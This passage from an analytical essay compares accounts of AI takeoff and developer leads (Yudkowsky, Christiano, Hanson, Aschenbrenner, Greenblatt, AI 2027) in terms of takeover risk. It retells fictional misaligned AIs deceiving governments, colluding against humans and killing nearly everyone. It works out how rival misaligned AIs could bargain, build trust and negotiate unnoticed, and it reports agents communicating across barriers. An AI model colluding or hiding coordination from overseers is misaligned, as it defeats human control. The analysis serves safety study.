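Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, guesses at how Christiano gets from there to the claim that no one wins outright. In this guess, runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back to some extent and would soon reach the level the leader had when the fight began, although the leader would have advanced further by then. Its author also suspects that even Christiano would expect a sudden single winner if someone dropped a self-improving AI into today's world, where nobody else had anything like it.

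Christiano's conclusion also depends on other developers following the leading developer closely, as the top few have so far. The slightly weaker AI might belong to the leading developer too. OpenAI, for example, was training a significantly more capable model before it had released GPT-6 Astra to customers. If one developer built every model near the frontier, progress could be perfectly smooth and that developer would still have no outside rivals.

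Yudkowsky disputes the second premise. He thinks an AI with 95 per cent of the ideas behind a powerful system may have much less than 95 per cent of its effect. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet its performance broke the previous trend. He asks which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Outside obstacles can also hide the effect of weaker AIs. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the delay comes from other steps. He therefore expects the world economy to stay on trend until it ends abruptly.

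Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly, because developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky answers that a small evolutionary change still made one species' intelligence far more general than its relatives', so AI developers could come across such a change too.

The highest ECI score has risen steadily since 2024, which supports Christiano's view that AI's abilities improve smoothly. But the index measures performance on tests, and Yudkowsky's argument is about how performance turns into power. Cyber ability jumped in April 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made the jump that month. So a developer may still have rivals after a sudden jump if competitors are using similar methods and amounts of computing power.

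The two views may describe different periods. The Issawiki page describes a scenario in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general ability, and sudden after that. It also quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher who thinks high-level AI is very unlikely to arrive before weaker AI that could be decisive in the hands of capable, well-resourced people. The first superintelligence could then be more capable than any other AI but still face governments and companies that have powerful narrower systems.

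### The race in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a rival that trails the leader. In its scenario, the competitors of a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's main rival is DeepCent, a Chinese project that stands in for developers such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The story splits in October 2027 into two endings, a race and a slowdown.

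| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 6 months | China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power |
| February 2027 | not given | China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model |
| August 2027 | 2 months | AI speeds up research on methods 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent |
| October 2027 | 2 months | A committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned |
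| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | OpenBrain uses Agent-5 internally |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | none | OpenBrain has shut down Agent-4 but has five times DeepCent's computing power |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | not given | The speed-up is 200-fold at OpenBrain and 150-fold at DeepCent |

The theft takes less than two hours. Six months later, in August, DeepCent's AIs speed up its research as much as OpenBrain's did in June, which puts DeepCent two months behind. DeepCent took six months to make the progress OpenBrain made in about four, with half as many chips and help from a spy who was still passing on OpenBrain's methods. The two-month lead is large in research terms, because OpenBrain's AIs were speeding up work on methods 10- to 25-fold between June and August. At the old human pace, the same progress on methods would have taken 20 to 50 months.

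In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China is now three months behind and offers major concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses. In 2028 a new Chinese model, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two AIs are misaligned in somewhat different ways, and they agree to support each other's interests against humans.

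Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries give their AIs factories and weapons. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace agreement and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, though humans believe it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

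In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker, more transparent model, so it loses its lead by December. By then the government has taken most of the computing power of the five leading American competitors and sold it to OpenBrain. Because OpenBrain has half the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has a tenth, OpenBrain slowly moves ahead again. It builds Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence, in April 2028.

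In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it is misaligned, and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 gets most of those resources because its side is stronger, and it reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells its own government a cover story about a peace treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup follows.

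DeepCent-2 betrays its developers in both endings. People are saved in the second ending because the stronger AI is aligned. A leading AI has to bargain with a rival that is a few months behind, and whether the bargain is good for humans depends on the leading AI's goals.

The story's figure for mid-2026 was about right. In late May, the best Chinese model was just over six months behind the best American one. The prediction was a modest success, because the gap had averaged seven months over the previous three years. Most of the story's claims about rivals have yet to be tested, because the theft doesn't happen until February 2027.

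AI 2027's treatment of other American developers is less convincing. In July 2027 they release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had about six months earlier, and then almost disappear from the race ending. In 2026, the leading American developers were usually closer in capability to one another than to the Chinese ones. A real Agent-5 would probably have to deal with the AIs of two or three American competitors as well as China's, any of which might expose it or refuse a bargain.

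### Leads preserved and leads spent

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that America's lead would depend largely on security. He expected that within a few years, American developers' better methods would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought poor security would let China steal those methods, or steal the weights of an AI that could automate research.

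The catch-up formula used earlier gives a lead of 10 to 25 months for a tenfold advantage in methods and 20 to 50 months for a hundredfold advantage, depending on how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls. Successful theft could remove nearly all of that lead at once. Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead, part of which America could use for safety work, with a two-month lead, which would leave no time for it.

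He assumes that the leading AI does what its developers want. If it is misaligned, the same security is a drawback, because it keeps the leader's methods from anyone who might build a rival. He also expected Chinese chips and power stations to support a serious challenge. So far China's chips have lagged badly, and the copying that has come to light in 2026 was mostly distillation, which doesn't give a follower the leader's weights.

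*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts situations by how much political will exists and how much time that allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, using its own lead | 2–9 months |
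| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | little; the team has limited computing power |

The estimated lead among today's top developers is one and a half to six and a half months, which best fits Plan C. Under that plan, the company would use the time to make its AIs trustworthy enough to take over the safety work, though the process might be rushed and "janky".

Time spent on safety shortens a company's lead. A company that uses its whole lead this way ends up level with its nearest rival, much as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. If the safety work fails, its misaligned AI will have a near-peer. A company that spends no time on safety keeps its full lead and is more likely to build a misaligned AI. The first misaligned superintelligence is therefore somewhat more likely than the average leading AI to have a long lead.

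A longer delay requires rivals to slow down too. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a new scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As with any joint pause, how close rivals ended up would depend on the terms of the deal. In the scenario's Plan D, the United States races ahead without slowing down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that, until recently, this was basically what the companies had said they would do. He was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had since broadly endorsed a petition, signed by 1,000 employees, for governments to be able to slow AI development.

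### Joint takeover

In a joint takeover, several misaligned AIs of similar strength act together, so the leader's near-peers don't restrain it. The race ending of *AI 2027* is an example. The AIs in it have the coordination advantage that Carlsmith describes, and none of them needs to be strong enough to win alone.

Rivals might prefer a deal to a war because war would destroy some of what they are fighting over. Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of beating the follower, and the war would destroy a fifth of the total. By fighting, the leader can expect 48 per cent of the original total (0.6 × 0.8) and the follower 32 per cent (0.4 × 0.8). Any split that gives the leader between 48 and 68 per cent leaves both at least as well off as a war would. If the leader's chance of winning were 95 per cent, the follower could expect only 4 per cent from fighting and might settle for little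 more. A smaller gap lets the follower demand a larger share, but it doesn't give the follower a reason to protect humans.

The AIs would also need to trust each other to keep the deal. In *AI 2027*, they manage this by designing a successor together, and each side gradually replaces its old AI with the new one. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything the other side has. Either side could hide a few data centres, but the new AI would search for them.

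It is unclear whether the first dangerous AIs could make a deal with each other. They would have to negotiate without their developers noticing, and each would need evidence that the other was telling the truth about its goals. That evidence would be harder to get because companies keep their models' weights and reasoning from competitors. AIs that are only slightly better than humans at cooperating might do no better than rival governments. Either AI could also report the other to humans, though it would risk being retrained itself.

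In 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. This is evidence that AIs can coordinate in secret, but it is weak evidence that AIs with different goals could agree on how to divide the world, because the agents all came from one developer. Having more AIs close to the leader in capability would make a secret agreement harder to reach and easier to expose, and would make it more likely that at least one AI was aligned.

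### The accounts compared

This table lists the lead each account assumes or implies. Aschenbrenner's figure is a tenfold advantage in methods, converted into months as above.

| Account | Assumed lead | Rival at takeover | Observed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Possibly short before the threshold, overwhelming after it | None that matters | General ability has risen steadily; two developers made large jumps in cyber ability in the same month |
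| Hanson | Small | Many, which trade with and copy one another | The top-scoring model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, but few companies compete at the frontier |
| Christiano | Small | Runners-up with almost equal AI | The top few developers' releases are within about four months of one another; most executives report no effect on productivity |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 3 months in November 2027 | A misaligned Chinese AI that joins the takeover | Chinese models were just over six months behind in May 2026, close to the story's figure for mid-2026 |
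| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None in December 2027, then a small lead | A misaligned Chinese AI that sells out to an aligned leader | OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 cost it up to about 25 days |
| Aschenbrenner | 10–25 months if methods stay secret, very little if they leak | Another country's AI | Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale and remain about half a year behind |
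| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | Developers that draw level if the leader spends its lead on safety | Estimated leads of 1.5–6.5 months among the top developers |
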